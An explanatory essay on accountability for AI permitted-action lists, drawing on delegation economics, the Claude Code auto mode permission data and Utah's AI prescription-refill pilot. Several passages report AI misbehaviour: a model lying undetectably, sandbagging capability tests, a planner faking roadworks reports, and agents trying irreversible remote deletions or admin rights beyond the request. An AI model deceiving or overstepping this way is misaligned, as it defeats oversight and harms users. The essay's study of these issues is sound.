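# Accountability for the people who define an AI system's permitted actions

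## What does it mean to make an AI system safe by listing what it may do?

A permitted-action list is a fixed set of actions that an autonomous system may take, together with the limits and conditions on each. Engineers use these lists when they cannot predict what a system will choose but can restrict its options. For example, a driverless taxi may carry passengers only on certain roads and in certain weather, and an autonomous weapon may fire only at certain kinds of target. A software agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as email or a web browser, may use only the tools that someone has switched on for it. Much of the system's safety then depends on the people who write the list. A bad choice by the system's model cannot lead to a dangerous action that they left off, but if they include one, the system can hurt someone while acting within its permissions.

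### A delivery robot and its list

Take an invented robot that carries groceries along city pavements. It has six permitted actions, and each is an entry on its list with its own limit:

| Entry | Limit |
|---|---|
| Drive forward | At most 6 km/h, on mapped pavement only |
| Stop | None |
| Reverse | At most 2 km/h and 3 metres, with a clear view behind |
| Cross at a signal | Only on the pedestrian green, with enough green left to reach the far kerb |
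| Cross at an unsignalled crossing | Only where the speed limit is 30 km/h or lower, with no vehicle within 50 metres |
| Call a remote operator | None |

The entries apply only within the operating conditions, which are the places, times and circumstances in which the robot may act at all. The robot may operate only in one mapped district, between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., when there is no snow or ice on the ground.

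Somebody had to make several separate decisions to produce this entry. One was whether the robot should cross roads without a signal at all. Allowing it shortens the robot's routes and reduces calls to the operator, but means the robot sometimes meets moving cars. Somebody also had to choose the numbers. At 6 km/h the robot needs a little over four seconds to cross a seven-metre road, and a car doing 30 km/h takes six seconds to cover 50 metres, so the 50-metre limit leaves a margin of nearly two seconds. A car doing 50 km/h covers the same distance in 3.6 seconds, before the robot has finished crossing. Whoever wrote "50 metres" was relying on drivers to obey the speed limit, perhaps without noticing. The ban on ice was a separate decision, and may have come from someone who knew a lot about the wheels but nothing about the crossings.

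Safety also depends on who may change the list. The manufacturer might let the delivery company lower the top speed but not raise it. That rule is itself a setting, so anyone who can edit it, or grant the right to edit it, could allow a higher speed.

### How the parts work together

The robot's model uses the camera images and the map to choose an action to propose. The enforcement layer, which is software or hardware, blocks any action not on the list before it reaches the wheels. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of software by trial and reward, call such a layer a shield. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two common forms. Where the actions are separate items, a mask removes the unsafe ones. Where an action is a quantity, the layer can move the proposed value back into the safe range. On a red signal, the robot's layer would mask "cross at a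 signal", and if the model proposed 8 km/h, the layer would send 6 km/h to the wheels. The access control vocabulary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the rules from the machinery in the same way. A policy states the correct behaviour, and other components compute and enforce each decision under it.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an exact definition. Let *S* be the set of situations and *A* the set of actions. The model's policy π assigns one action, π(*s*), to each situation *s* in *S*. The shield ∇ assigns each situation a subset of *A*, ∇(*s*), containing the allowed actions. The combined system must always take an action in ∇(*s*). If π(*s*) is in ∇(*s*), the system must take π(*s*), which leaves the choice of the best allowed action to the model.

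The definition doesn't cover what happens after an action is blocked. The paper's own software takes whichever remaining action its learning method rates highest. For a robot at a blocked crossing, that could mean stopping, reversing or calling the operator. Somebody has to decide which, and make sure that at least one action is always permitted. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software assistants that offer help unasked, always keeps silence among the permitted actions. The robot's nearest equivalent is "stop", but a robot that stops halfway across a road is an obstacle, whereas an assistant that stays silent usually does its user little harm.

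The same survey explains why permission has to be a hard limit. If an unauthorised crossing only carried a penalty, a long enough delay to a delivery could outweigh it. In Tang and colleagues' model, no benefit, however large, makes an unauthorised action available. The record of permissions changes only after a verified event, such as someone giving or withdrawing consent, and a user's apparent contentment does not count as consent.

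All of this assumes that enforcement works. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for software agents and found that twelve enforce permissions deterministically, meaning either with ordinary code that doesn't use AI or by asking the user to decide. Several others rely on an AI model to judge what is allowed or to write the enforcement code, and the model can make mistakes or be misled by an attacker. None of the 21 came with a proof that its enforcement was correct.

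### Allowed lists, forbidden lists and unforeseen circumstances

The alternative is a list of forbidden actions. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015) explains the difference for programs on an organisation's computers. Antivirus software blocks only programs known to be bad, whereas a whitelist, or allowed list, blocks every program not known to be good. A program that nobody has classified can therefore run under antivirus software but not under a whitelist. Similarly, if nobody at the robot's manufacturer thought about escalators, the six-entry list would still keep the robot off them, because "drive forward" covers only mapped pavement. A list of forbidden actions would let the robot ride an escalator until someone added an entry to prohibit it.

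Omissions from an allowed list are also easier to notice, because the system refuses something useful and people complain. An omission from a forbidden list lets a harmful action through, possibly without anyone noticing. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, includes incomplete forbidden lists in its catalogue as *CWE-184*. *CWE-184* advises developers to use forbidden lists only to spot suspicious activity and to rely on allowed lists and other measures for protection.

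Allowed lists take more work to maintain, and Sedgewick and colleagues warn that an organisation will need dedicated staff to do it. They consider the method most practical on centrally managed machines that do the same work from day to day. They also describe a graylist for items that nobody has yet judged safe or harmful. When one of these items comes up, the computer might ask the user or alert an administrator. The sixth entry on the robot's list, the call to a remote operator, can serve the same purpose.

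MITRE's *Permissive List of Allowed Inputs* describes a typical flaw of allowed lists, which is that they let in something unsafe because whoever wrote the list assumed it was safe. Sedgewick and colleagues give the example of a whitelist that identifies programs by file name alone, which lets an attacker run a malicious program by giving it a trusted name. The robot's 50-metre limit is too loose in a similar way. It permits the robot to cross in front of a motorcycle that is 60 metres away and travelling at 60 km/h, which will arrive before the robot reaches the kerb.

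Operating conditions are meant to reduce this problem by restricting the circumstances as well as the actions. For vehicles, these conditions are called the operational design domain. The usual definition, from the engineering association SAE International, covers the conditions for which designers built a driving feature, including weather, geography, time of day and road characteristics. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that this definition never explains what an "operating condition" is, and proposes three terms instead. The operational domain is all the surroundings in which vehicles travel. The operational design domain is the part in which designers built a particular vehicle to operate safely. The specification is the written text that defines that part. Shakeri's example has three statements: the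 road is a motorway, no pedestrians are present, and the speed is at most 60 km/h. Each is true or false at a given place and time, and the vehicle may operate only while all three are true.

As Shakeri points out, the domain can be infinite, but its written specification has to be a finite set of statements. Some attributes will be missing. For example, some standards might include the type of asphalt, while others leave it out as too fine a detail. A missing attribute can take any value without triggering a check. An allowed list therefore protects against actions nobody thought of, but much less well against permitted actions in circumstances nobody thought of. The robot's list rules out ice but has no line about floodwater, so a flooded pavement in the right district at noon in July meets all of its operating conditions.

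### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Somebody may later have to explain why that line is missing. The usual word for this duty is accountability, which writers use very loosely. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations alone that found 113 distinct conceptions of the term.

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens gives a narrower and more usable definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a person or a body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, since without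 it the actor is only supplying information. The word "sanctions" would be too narrow, because many ombudsmen obtain redress without being able to punish anyone formally. His later paper *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality that people praise in a conscientious official and that an engineer can have without answering to anyone.

The definition excludes much of what is called accountability. Publishing the list on the robot manufacturer's website is transparency, since no particular forum has to examine it. A city order to lower the top speed is control, and the delivery company's consultation with residents before the launch is participation. Accountability begins when, for example, a city safety board can summon the manufacturer, ask why the limit is 50 metres and not 80, judge the answer and suspend the permit. It happens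 mainly after the fact, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also holds. But Bovens adds that people who expect questions often adjust their conduct beforehand.

Bovens describes two difficulties that apply to lists. The first, the problem of many eyes, is that several forums judge the same conduct by different criteria. A court would ask whether the 50-metre limit was lawful, a professional association whether it was competent work, and a city council whether voters will put up with it. The second, the problem of many hands, is that outsiders struggle to find out who contributed what to a decision, and the people who introduced a rule have often left before its faults show. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head on everyone's behalf, any member for the whole organisation's conduct, or each person for their own part. Bovens considers the last option the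 most morally adequate, but it requires the forum to know who did what, which holding the whole organisation to account largely avoids.

Moral responsibility is different because it concerns whether a person deserves blame or praise, and someone can help cause something without deserving either. Cranefield and Oren repeat an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick in which someone leaves a bus seat empty and two strangers sit together and later marry. Nobody calls the first passenger to account for the marriage. Conversely, an engineer may have to account for a reasonable limit that never hurt anyone. Some philosophers worry about a responsibility gap, a case in which a machine does harm and no person can fairly be blamed.

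Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it. It overlaps with accountability, since a court hearing a claim is also a forum. But a company can owe compensation even if no employee was at fault, and an insurer can settle a claim before anyone explains how the limit came about.

### The parties, and the list as a decision of its own

The developer is the organisation that builds the AI model or the system around it. For the robot, one firm might train the driving model and another might build the machine and write the first version of the list. The deployer, here the delivery company, puts the system to use and often adjusts its list. The user directs the system day to day, like the shop worker who loads the robot and sends it off. The customer, who is waiting at home for the groceries, pays for the result. A regulator can impose legal limits. A standards body publishes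 technical definitions and methods, including much of the vocabulary for operating conditions. The robot might also hit a pedestrian who has none of these roles.

Users of software agents sometimes write entries on the list themselves. Michael and Roesner distinguish product-level rules, which are the same for everyone, from user-level rules. They imagine a product-level rule that blocks an agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. This rule would stop the agent from booking through a specialist travel service for a user who wants that, and it would let the agent send passport details to an airline even if the user never wants to share them.

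Writing the list is separate work from training the model, which affects the actions the model proposes. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) places the shield outside the learning rule, so the developer can use any learning algorithm with the same kind of shield. The robot's developers could retrain the driving model every month without changing the 50-metre limit, or raise the limit to 80 metres in an afternoon without retraining anything. Someone training the model wants to know how often it chooses well, while someone writing the list has to ask what happens when the model makes the worst choice the list permits. Operating the system is a third job, in which the shop worker and the remote operator make decisions on the day, within limits that other people set months earlier.

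This separation is not always clear. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that its software keeps revising from new data, and five of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's review predict permissions from the user's request or other context. Such systems may contain entries that no person wrote, but people still have to choose the standard the software applies. In Tang and colleagues' model, an authorised action is admissible only if the probability of a loss greater than *H* is no more than ε. Data can help estimate that probability, but somebody has to decide how large a loss is unacceptable and how much risk of it to tolerate.

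## How much does the author of the list decide?

Economists have studied a similar problem, called delegation, since the late 1970s. A principal, such as a company's head office, lets an agent, such as a division manager, choose a project. The two want different things, and the principal can't pay the agent to choose well, so its only tool is a rule about which projects the agent may pick. The author of a permitted-action list is in the principal's position, and the AI system is in the agent's. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Armstrong and Vickers (2010) worked out the best rule for a principal who does not know which projects the agent has found. They found that if the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the principal should forbid some projects that would benefit it.

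### The model of delegated project choice

Each project is worth *u* to the agent and *v* to the principal. (In the full model the principal may also care about the agent's payoff.) The number of available projects is random, and each one is an independent draw from a distribution that the principal knows. The principal commits to a set of permitted projects before the agent sees what is available. The agent then takes the permitted project with the highest *u*. The principal can check the features of that project but never sees the others. If no permitted project is available, both get zero.

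The working version, Armstrong and Vickers (2008), gives the derivation. Among projects worth the same *u* to the agent, only the share that the principal permits affects the agent's behaviour, so the principal may as well permit those with the highest *v*. The best rule is therefore to permit a project only if *v* is at least a threshold *r*(*u*).

A naive principal would set the threshold at zero and permit any project that does it more good than harm. Suppose it now raises the threshold slightly for projects that the agent likes. The principal loses only projects that were worth almost nothing to it. Sometimes the agent takes another permitted project instead, and on average that replacement is worth clearly more than zero to the principal, so the principal gains more than it loses. It should keep raising *r*(*u*) until a project exactly on the threshold is worth as much to it as whatever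 the agent would have chosen next. The threshold is furthest above zero for the projects that the agent likes most, because those can displace the widest range of alternatives.

Armstrong and Vickers solve one case exactly. Let *u* be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *v* evenly between −1 and 1, with no link between them, and let the number of projects follow a Poisson distribution (a standard model for random counts) with mean μ. If the principal cares only about *v*, then

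*r*(*u*) = μ*u* / (4 + μ*u*).

When the agent has two projects on average, the principal should refuse the agent's favourite kind of project unless it is worth at least 0.33. With ten projects on average, the minimum rises to 0.71. An agent with many options should therefore get a much shorter list of permitted projects, which is an uncomfortable result for anyone writing a list for a capable system.

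The bias can reverse in a second version of the model, where the agent must spend effort to find projects. The principal may then do best by permitting a few projects that harm it, so that searching is worthwhile for the agent. A route planner needs no such incentive, so the first version fits the robot better.

### Two crossings

Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a road. It can always use the unsignalled crossing, which is worth 1 to the owner. The planner, the part of the driving model that picks routes, scores that crossing at 3 because it is quick. The signal crossing is open with probability *p*, since roadworks sometimes close it. It is worth 4 to the owner because it is safer, but the planner scores it at only 2. Staying put is worth 0.

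If the list contains both entries, the planner always picks the unsignalled crossing and the owner gets 1. If it contains only the signal crossing, the owner gets 4 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4*p*. The owner should therefore ban the unsignalled crossing whenever *p* exceeds 1/4, even though that crossing is worth having when nothing else is available. A web note, *A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*, gives a starker example with two projects. One is always feasible and worth 10 to the principal, and the other is feasible 70% of the time and worth 100. The agent slightly prefers the first, so the principal gets 10 by permitting both but an average of 70 by permitting only the second.

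A reviewer who checks whether each entry on the robot's list does more good than harm would approve both crossings. To find the fault, the reviewer would need to know what else the robot could have done, how often it could have done it, and how the planner scores each option, none of which is on the list.

More elaborate rules can do better than either list:

| Rule | Owner's average result | If *p* = 0.2 | If *p* = 0.5 |
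|---|---|---|---|
| Permit both crossings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Permit only the signal crossing | 4*p* | 0.8 | 2 |
| Approve just under two-thirds of requests to use the unsignalled crossing | about 4*p* + ⅔(1 − *p*) | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Permit the unsignalled crossing only when the signal crossing is unavailable | 1 + 3*p* | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The last rule is the best, but the enforcement layer has to determine whether the signal crossing is really unavailable, which the principal in the model cannot see. A good map and camera might make this possible. If the layer relied on the planner's own report, training for a high score could produce a planner that reports roadworks that don't exist.

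The random rule works because a two-thirds chance of scoring 3 is worth no more to the planner than a certain 2, so a slightly lower chance makes the signal crossing the better proposal. It fails if the planner can ask again after a refusal. Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, study such rules for a principal who doesn't know which projects are likely to be available. The principal wants to minimise its worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between its payoff from its favourite available project and the payoff it gets. When the agent can propose one project, they prove that the principal should always approve projects it values highly, and approve the rest with a probability that falls as the agent's payoff rises. Letting the agent propose two projects at once lowers the worst-case regret, but allowing more than two lowers it no further. Armstrong and Vickers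 doubted that anyone could commit to a random rule in practice. Software makes the commitment easy, but after an accident an owner might struggle to explain to a city safety board that the robot's crossing had been approved at random.

Simple lists still give their authors a good deal of control. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) compare a principal who delegates a search with one who searches personally. In the version closest to the robot's case, both sides know the possible options and the chance that each is feasible, but only the agent learns which ones are. They prove that the principal can always choose a permitted set that secures at least half of what it would have obtained alone, however badly the agent's interests fit its own. An owner who picked the robot's crossing personally would average 1 + 3*p*. The better of the two simple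 lists compares least well at *p* = 1/4, where it secures 57% of that average. But the theorem assumes that the principal knows what each option is worth. The guarantee does not cover an author who values the unsignalled crossing at 1 when rare collisions make its true average −5.

The author also has to leave the list alone once it is written. If the robot gets stuck because the signal crossing is closed, the owner will be tempted to permit the other crossing. Li (2023), in *Full Discretion is Inevitable*, extends Armstrong and Vickers's model to a principal who can revise the permitted set each time the agent proposes nothing. A patient agent then holds back even when it has a permitted project, so that the principal concludes that none is available and widens the set. Li proves that if the agent is patient enough, the only equilibrium is for the principal to permit everything from the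 start. A delivery company that wants faster routes could bargain like this by reporting every failed delivery to the manufacturer until it relaxes the list, although a route planner does not. The manufacturer's refusal would be more believable if a regulator had to approve each new entry.

### Safe entries that combine into harm

In Armstrong and Vickers's model the agent chooses only one project, but a robot takes many actions in sequence. With six permitted actions and ten steps, there are 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 possible sequences, before the limits on each action rule some of them out. Someone who judged one sequence per second would need about 700 days. Adding a seventh action would raise the count to 282,475,249, more than quadrupling the number of sequences the list's author has to consider.

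Some harmful sequences consist entirely of acceptable steps. The robot may reverse up to 3 metres when it has a clear view behind, but nothing limits how often it may do so. Ten reversals in a row could take it 30 metres backwards along a busy pavement. A software agent's list might permit it to read its user's private files and to post to a public website. Each permission is useful, but together they let the agent publish the files.

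*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) allows a single "action" to be a complete sequence of steps, so a principal could in principle permit some sequences and forbid others. In practice, the author of the list writes six entries and never looks at most of the sequences those entries allow. Automated search can find some of the harmful sequences, but the author still has to decide what counts as harm over ten steps, and that may not follow from the decisions about single steps.

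### Entries that permit almost anything

For a software agent, a single entry such as "run code" covers every program the agent can write, and therefore nearly everything the computer account can do, including deleting files, sending messages, and starting other programs. In the delegation model, the principal can check whether a chosen project meets the threshold. But the author who permits "run code" has approved only a label, which covers projects ranging from adding two numbers to wiping a disk.

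How much this matters depends on how far the author trusts the system. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes delegating one kind of decision from delegating any decision. People sensibly let financial advisers with somewhat different interests manage their investments, because the advisers know more. Being willing to delegate every possible decision is far more demanding. The paper proves that it requires near-perfect agreement, meaning that whenever the principal, knowing the agent's beliefs and values, would prefer one act to another, the agent must prefer it too. The paper also notes that an agent with greater reach, meaning more available acts, faces different problems from those the principal would have faced. This can count for or against delegation, since some of the new problems may be better and others worse.

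A broad entry moves the author from limited towards unlimited delegation, and the length of the list often doesn't show it. What the agent can do then depends mostly on the limits attached to the entry. An entry such as "run code" is much narrower if the code can run only in one folder, for one minute and without a network connection. But a system administrator who never saw the list may have set those restrictions, and would then have decided more about the agent's behaviour than the person who wrote the entry.

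### Missing entries

Under the delegation model's assumptions, if the agent has no permitted option, the status quo continues and harms nobody. This is reasonable for a company that turns down a merger, but inaction by a physical system can be harmful.

Suppose the owner loses *L* if the robot fails to cross, perhaps because it is carrying medicine or blocking a narrow pavement. The list with only the signal crossing now gives the owner 4*p* − *L*(1 − *p*), so banning the other crossing is better for the owner only if *p* exceeds (1 + *L*)/(4 + *L*). This threshold is the original 1/4 when *L* is 0, 2/3 when *L* is 5 and 7/8 when *L* is 20. The case for leaving out a mediocre entry therefore weakens quickly as *L* grows.

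In an emergency, every permitted action may be bad. Suppose the robot is in a traffic lane, 2.5 metres from the kerb, and a motorcycle travelling at 60 km/h is 20 metres away and will arrive in 1.2 seconds. At its limit of 6 km/h, the robot needs 1.5 seconds to get clear. Reversing at 2 km/h is even slower, and stopping leaves it in the way. Moving at 12 km/h would clear the lane in 0.75 seconds (ignoring the time to accelerate), but the list forbids it. Whoever set the 6 km/h limit was probably thinking of pedestrians on the pavement.

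### When nobody knows what the AI system is aiming at

The two-crossings calculation used the planner's scores, but the author of a list for a modern AI system often has only a rough idea of what training has made the system pursue. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses delegation to an AI that may be either fully aligned with its designer or fully opposed. The designer in their model limits the information the AI receives, not its actions, so the results apply to permitted-action lists only by analogy.

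In their medical example, a designer decides which patients to treat. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, treating someone who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows that 40% of patients need treatment, and gives the AI a patient attribute that splits the population into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the 40% group contains exactly the people who need treatment and an aligned AI reports this. The designer then treats that group, for an average value of 0.4 per patient. An opposed AI can report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. The designer cannot detect the lie because two-thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the known total. The designer then treats the larger group, where nobody needs it, for an average value of −0.6 per patient.

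A designer who lets the AI single out only a small share of patients limits both how good and how bad the outcome can be. Up to a share of 20%, the best case improves as fast as the worst case deteriorates. Increasing the share from 20% to the full 40% raises the best case from 0.2 to 0.4 but lowers the worst case from −0.2 to −0.6. Fudenberg and Liang prove the general version, in which the right amount of room to give the AI depends on how much weight the designer puts on the AI being opposed. If that weight is above one-half, the designer should give the AI no extra information. If something similar holds for lists, an author cannot justify a list's length without estimating how likely the system is to misuse it.

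Bergemann and colleagues show that testing the AI first can fail to supply that estimate. In their model, the right action is a number between 0 and 1, such as the correct sum to spend on an order, and the AI aims too high by a fixed bias. The designer sets a cap on spending. For a sufficiently capable AI with a known bias, the best cap is 1 minus the bias, so a bias of 0.25 gives a cap of 0.75. A designer who doesn't know the bias can set the cap according to a capability test. An AI can deliberately do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging, but it cannot fake an ability that it lacks.

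The result depends on how bias relates to capability. If more capable systems are less biased, the designer can give higher scorers a looser cap, and does as well as if it knew everything. If more capable systems are more biased, the designer would like to give high scorers a tighter cap, but a capable system could then score low to get the looser one. The designer's best option is then to set one cap for every system, so the test doesn't help. Bergemann and colleagues prove this for rules that set only an upper limit, in a setting they describe as deliberately stylised. Nobody knows which pattern holds for real systems, but AI companies already tie deployment to capability tests.

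### Restrictions that reward a false report

Users also affect what a list permits, because many entries depend on what the user tells the system. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proves that a restriction on a delegate cannot be binding, truthful and capability-preserving at once. A restriction is binding if an honest request leads to something other than the user's best reachable outcome, truthful if the user can do no better than to make an honest request, and capability-preserving if some request still leads to that best outcome. If a restriction is both binding and capability-preserving, some request other than the honest one leads to the best outcome, so the user gains by making that request and the restriction is not truthful.

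Suppose the robot's list permits the unsignalled crossing only for deliveries that the shop worker marks as urgent. A worker who wants the groceries delivered quickly will mark them urgent. The manufacturer could remove the crossing altogether. Workers would then have no reason to misreport, but deliveries that really are urgent would lose the fast route. Dube also proves that no design of the restriction avoids the loss. When an honest request falls well short of the best outcome, the user's loss in capability plus their possible gain from misreporting cannot fall below a fixed minimum. Once the total reaches that minimum, a designer can reduce one only by increasing the other.

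Dube tested the idea on 25 commercial language models from five providers, each bidding for a client in a simulated auction. The test software reduced every bid above 40, keeping only 40% of the excess. With every model, clients did better on average by overstating what the item was worth to them. For 17 of the models, which all bid identically, the best overstatement averaged 1.76 times the true value. The reduction came from the test software, not from the models' own safety training. The three-way conflict is a theorem, but Dube is interpreting when treating a language model's safety training as a restriction of this kind and jailbreaking as the false report.

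### Choosing what to show

The system itself can narrow the options further when a person makes the final choice. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) defines "selection power" as the ability to influence a decision by determining which options exist, which ones the decision-maker sees and how they are described. The paper is about the AI agent's power, but the definition fits the author of a list at least as well. If the robot offered its remote operator three permitted routes but left out the best one, which goes through the signal crossing, the operator would lose that option and the enforcement layer would have nothing to block.

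Their remedy is a proposed architecture, not a theorem. Software outside the agent generates the options and shortlists them partly at random, and taking no action is always a possible result. They tested it on simulated financial decisions in which the agent tried to manipulate scores, ordering and wording. The agent could no longer guarantee the outcome it favoured, but some options were still chosen more often than others.

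## Who chooses the permitted actions in practice?

Several parties usually write the list of permitted actions, and some of them don't know what the others have allowed. In the delegation models, a single party sets the rule and then leaves it alone. Three cases from 2026 show how people divide the choice. They involve programmers using a software agent, patients renewing prescriptions through a chatbot in Utah, and a military customer that objected to its supplier's limits.

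### Claude Code and its users

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a software agent that writes and runs programs on a user's computer. In its original mode, it asks the user before running a command or changing a file. The user can answer each time or write an "allow-rule", which permits all commands of a certain kind in advance. Anthropic permits some harmless actions by default, such as reading and searching files, but users choose most of the other permitted actions.

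Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. When the agent presented plans for whole tasks, users rejected 39% of them, so they were willing to refuse when they thought the question was worth reading.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule nearly as broad, such as "allow anything run with Python". If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one, in effect letting the AI run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts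 switched off.

Experienced users give the agent more freedom. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic analysis of usage records. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving each step and start watching for trouble. This is a reasonable way to supervise work that the user can undo, but interrupting the agent doesn't help once a command has wiped a disk.

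All of these figures come from records of behaviour, not from a survey. They show what users allowed but not whether users understood how much they were allowing.

### The test of people against a classifier

Anthropic's alternative is "auto mode", which replaces most of the permission prompts with a classifier, an AI model that judges each proposed action. To compare it with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command had no effect.

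The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier stopped 800 that a tester had approved and let through only six that a tester had stopped. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the task was artificial. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so a programmer connected to a company's live database might have read the prompts more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated are usually more careful than normal, which would make the real figure even lower. The headline comparison also counts only one kind of error, so a useless classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

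Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article about an earlier version, reports both kinds of error. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from the company's own staff. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The evidence therefore supports only the limited conclusion that the classifier does better than people who have stopped reading what they approve.

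Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so users who followed that advice would have put riskier work in the manual group.

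### How the new default moved the decision

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Users who had already fixed a different default kept it, and business customers on the Enterprise plan got more time to review the change. For everyone else, the person or company making each decision changed roughly as follows:

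| Proposed action | With manual approval | In auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Search the project's files | Anthropic's built-in list permits it | No change |
| Edit a file in the project | The user decides | Anthropic's rules permit it without a check |
| Run a code formatter that the user has allowed | The user's rule permits it | No change |
| Run any Python program, where the user has allowed them all | The user's rule permits it | The classifier decides, ignoring the user's rule |
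| Run a command that no rule covers | The user decides | The classifier decides |
| Send confidential code to an outside website | The user decides | Anthropic's rules forbid it |

The fourth row shows the clearest transfer of authority. Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to permit almost anything, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. The rule stays in the user's settings file and applies again if the user leaves auto mode.

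Anthropic also wrote most of the classifier's instructions. A fixed part explains how to work out what a command really does and whether the user has authorised it. Users can edit three other parts, which list the systems to trust, the actions to block and the exceptions. Anthropic's defaults, which include more than twenty blocking rules, apply unless the user changes them.

The fixed part also gives Anthropic the less obvious power to decide what a user's words permit. In one incident, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project. The agent tried to delete the shared copies on a remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Under Anthropic's rules, such a vague request doesn't authorise an irreversible deletion. The classifier still makes mistakes about what users have authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic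 examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent.

A classifier can make distinctions that a fixed list can't. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing records, the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. A list that permitted "assign a role" would have allowed this, but the classifier blocked the assignment after comparing it with the request. However, enforcement now depends on an AI model's judgement, which can vary from case to case.

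Users can change modes with a keystroke, unless their employer has turned auto mode off. Administrators can set a default for a whole organisation. The healthcare company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, so some of its programmers may be working under a list they did not contribute to.

Before the change, which no outside body had to approve, Anthropic ran tests with its own staff, the paid testers and outside security researchers. If a harmful command runs under manual approval, the record shows that a user agreed to it, even if that user had been clicking through dozens of prompts that day. In auto mode, the record leads back to a classifier and to rules that mostly come from one company. That makes it easier to identify who made the choice, although Anthropic still tells users that auto mode does not eliminate risk.

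### Utah's list of renewable drugs

In Utah, the state and a company called Doctronic wrote the list of drugs for which Doctronic's AI chatbot can renew existing prescriptions, because few patients could write a safe list themselves. The system checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the medicine's label and a pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. If it finds no problem, it approves the renewal. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician.

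Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it temporarily waive state rules for AI products if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed contract, despite its title. The Office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed it in October 2025, and Doctronic's service opened in January 2026. The system may renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only for the 192 drugs listed in a schedule to the contract. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

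Doctronic proposed the list of drugs its AI could refill in Utah. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company left out all injectable drugs for safety and hopes to add more medicines later. The state asked several Utah-licensed physicians and pharmacists to review the proposed list. They recommended removing several more drugs, and Doctronic did so before the launch.

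Changing the list takes a written amendment signed by both sides, so Doctronic can't add a drug by itself. The Office can also prescribe further safeguards and end the agreement at any time for any reason.

#### The rules that the state set aside

The agreement permits the AI system to authorise renewals, a task that state law reserves for licensed professionals. For these renewals, the Division promised not to enforce the rules on unlawful conduct, which include the ban on practising without a licence. It also relaxed parts of the telehealth law. For example, the system does not have to produce medical records and make them available to the patient.

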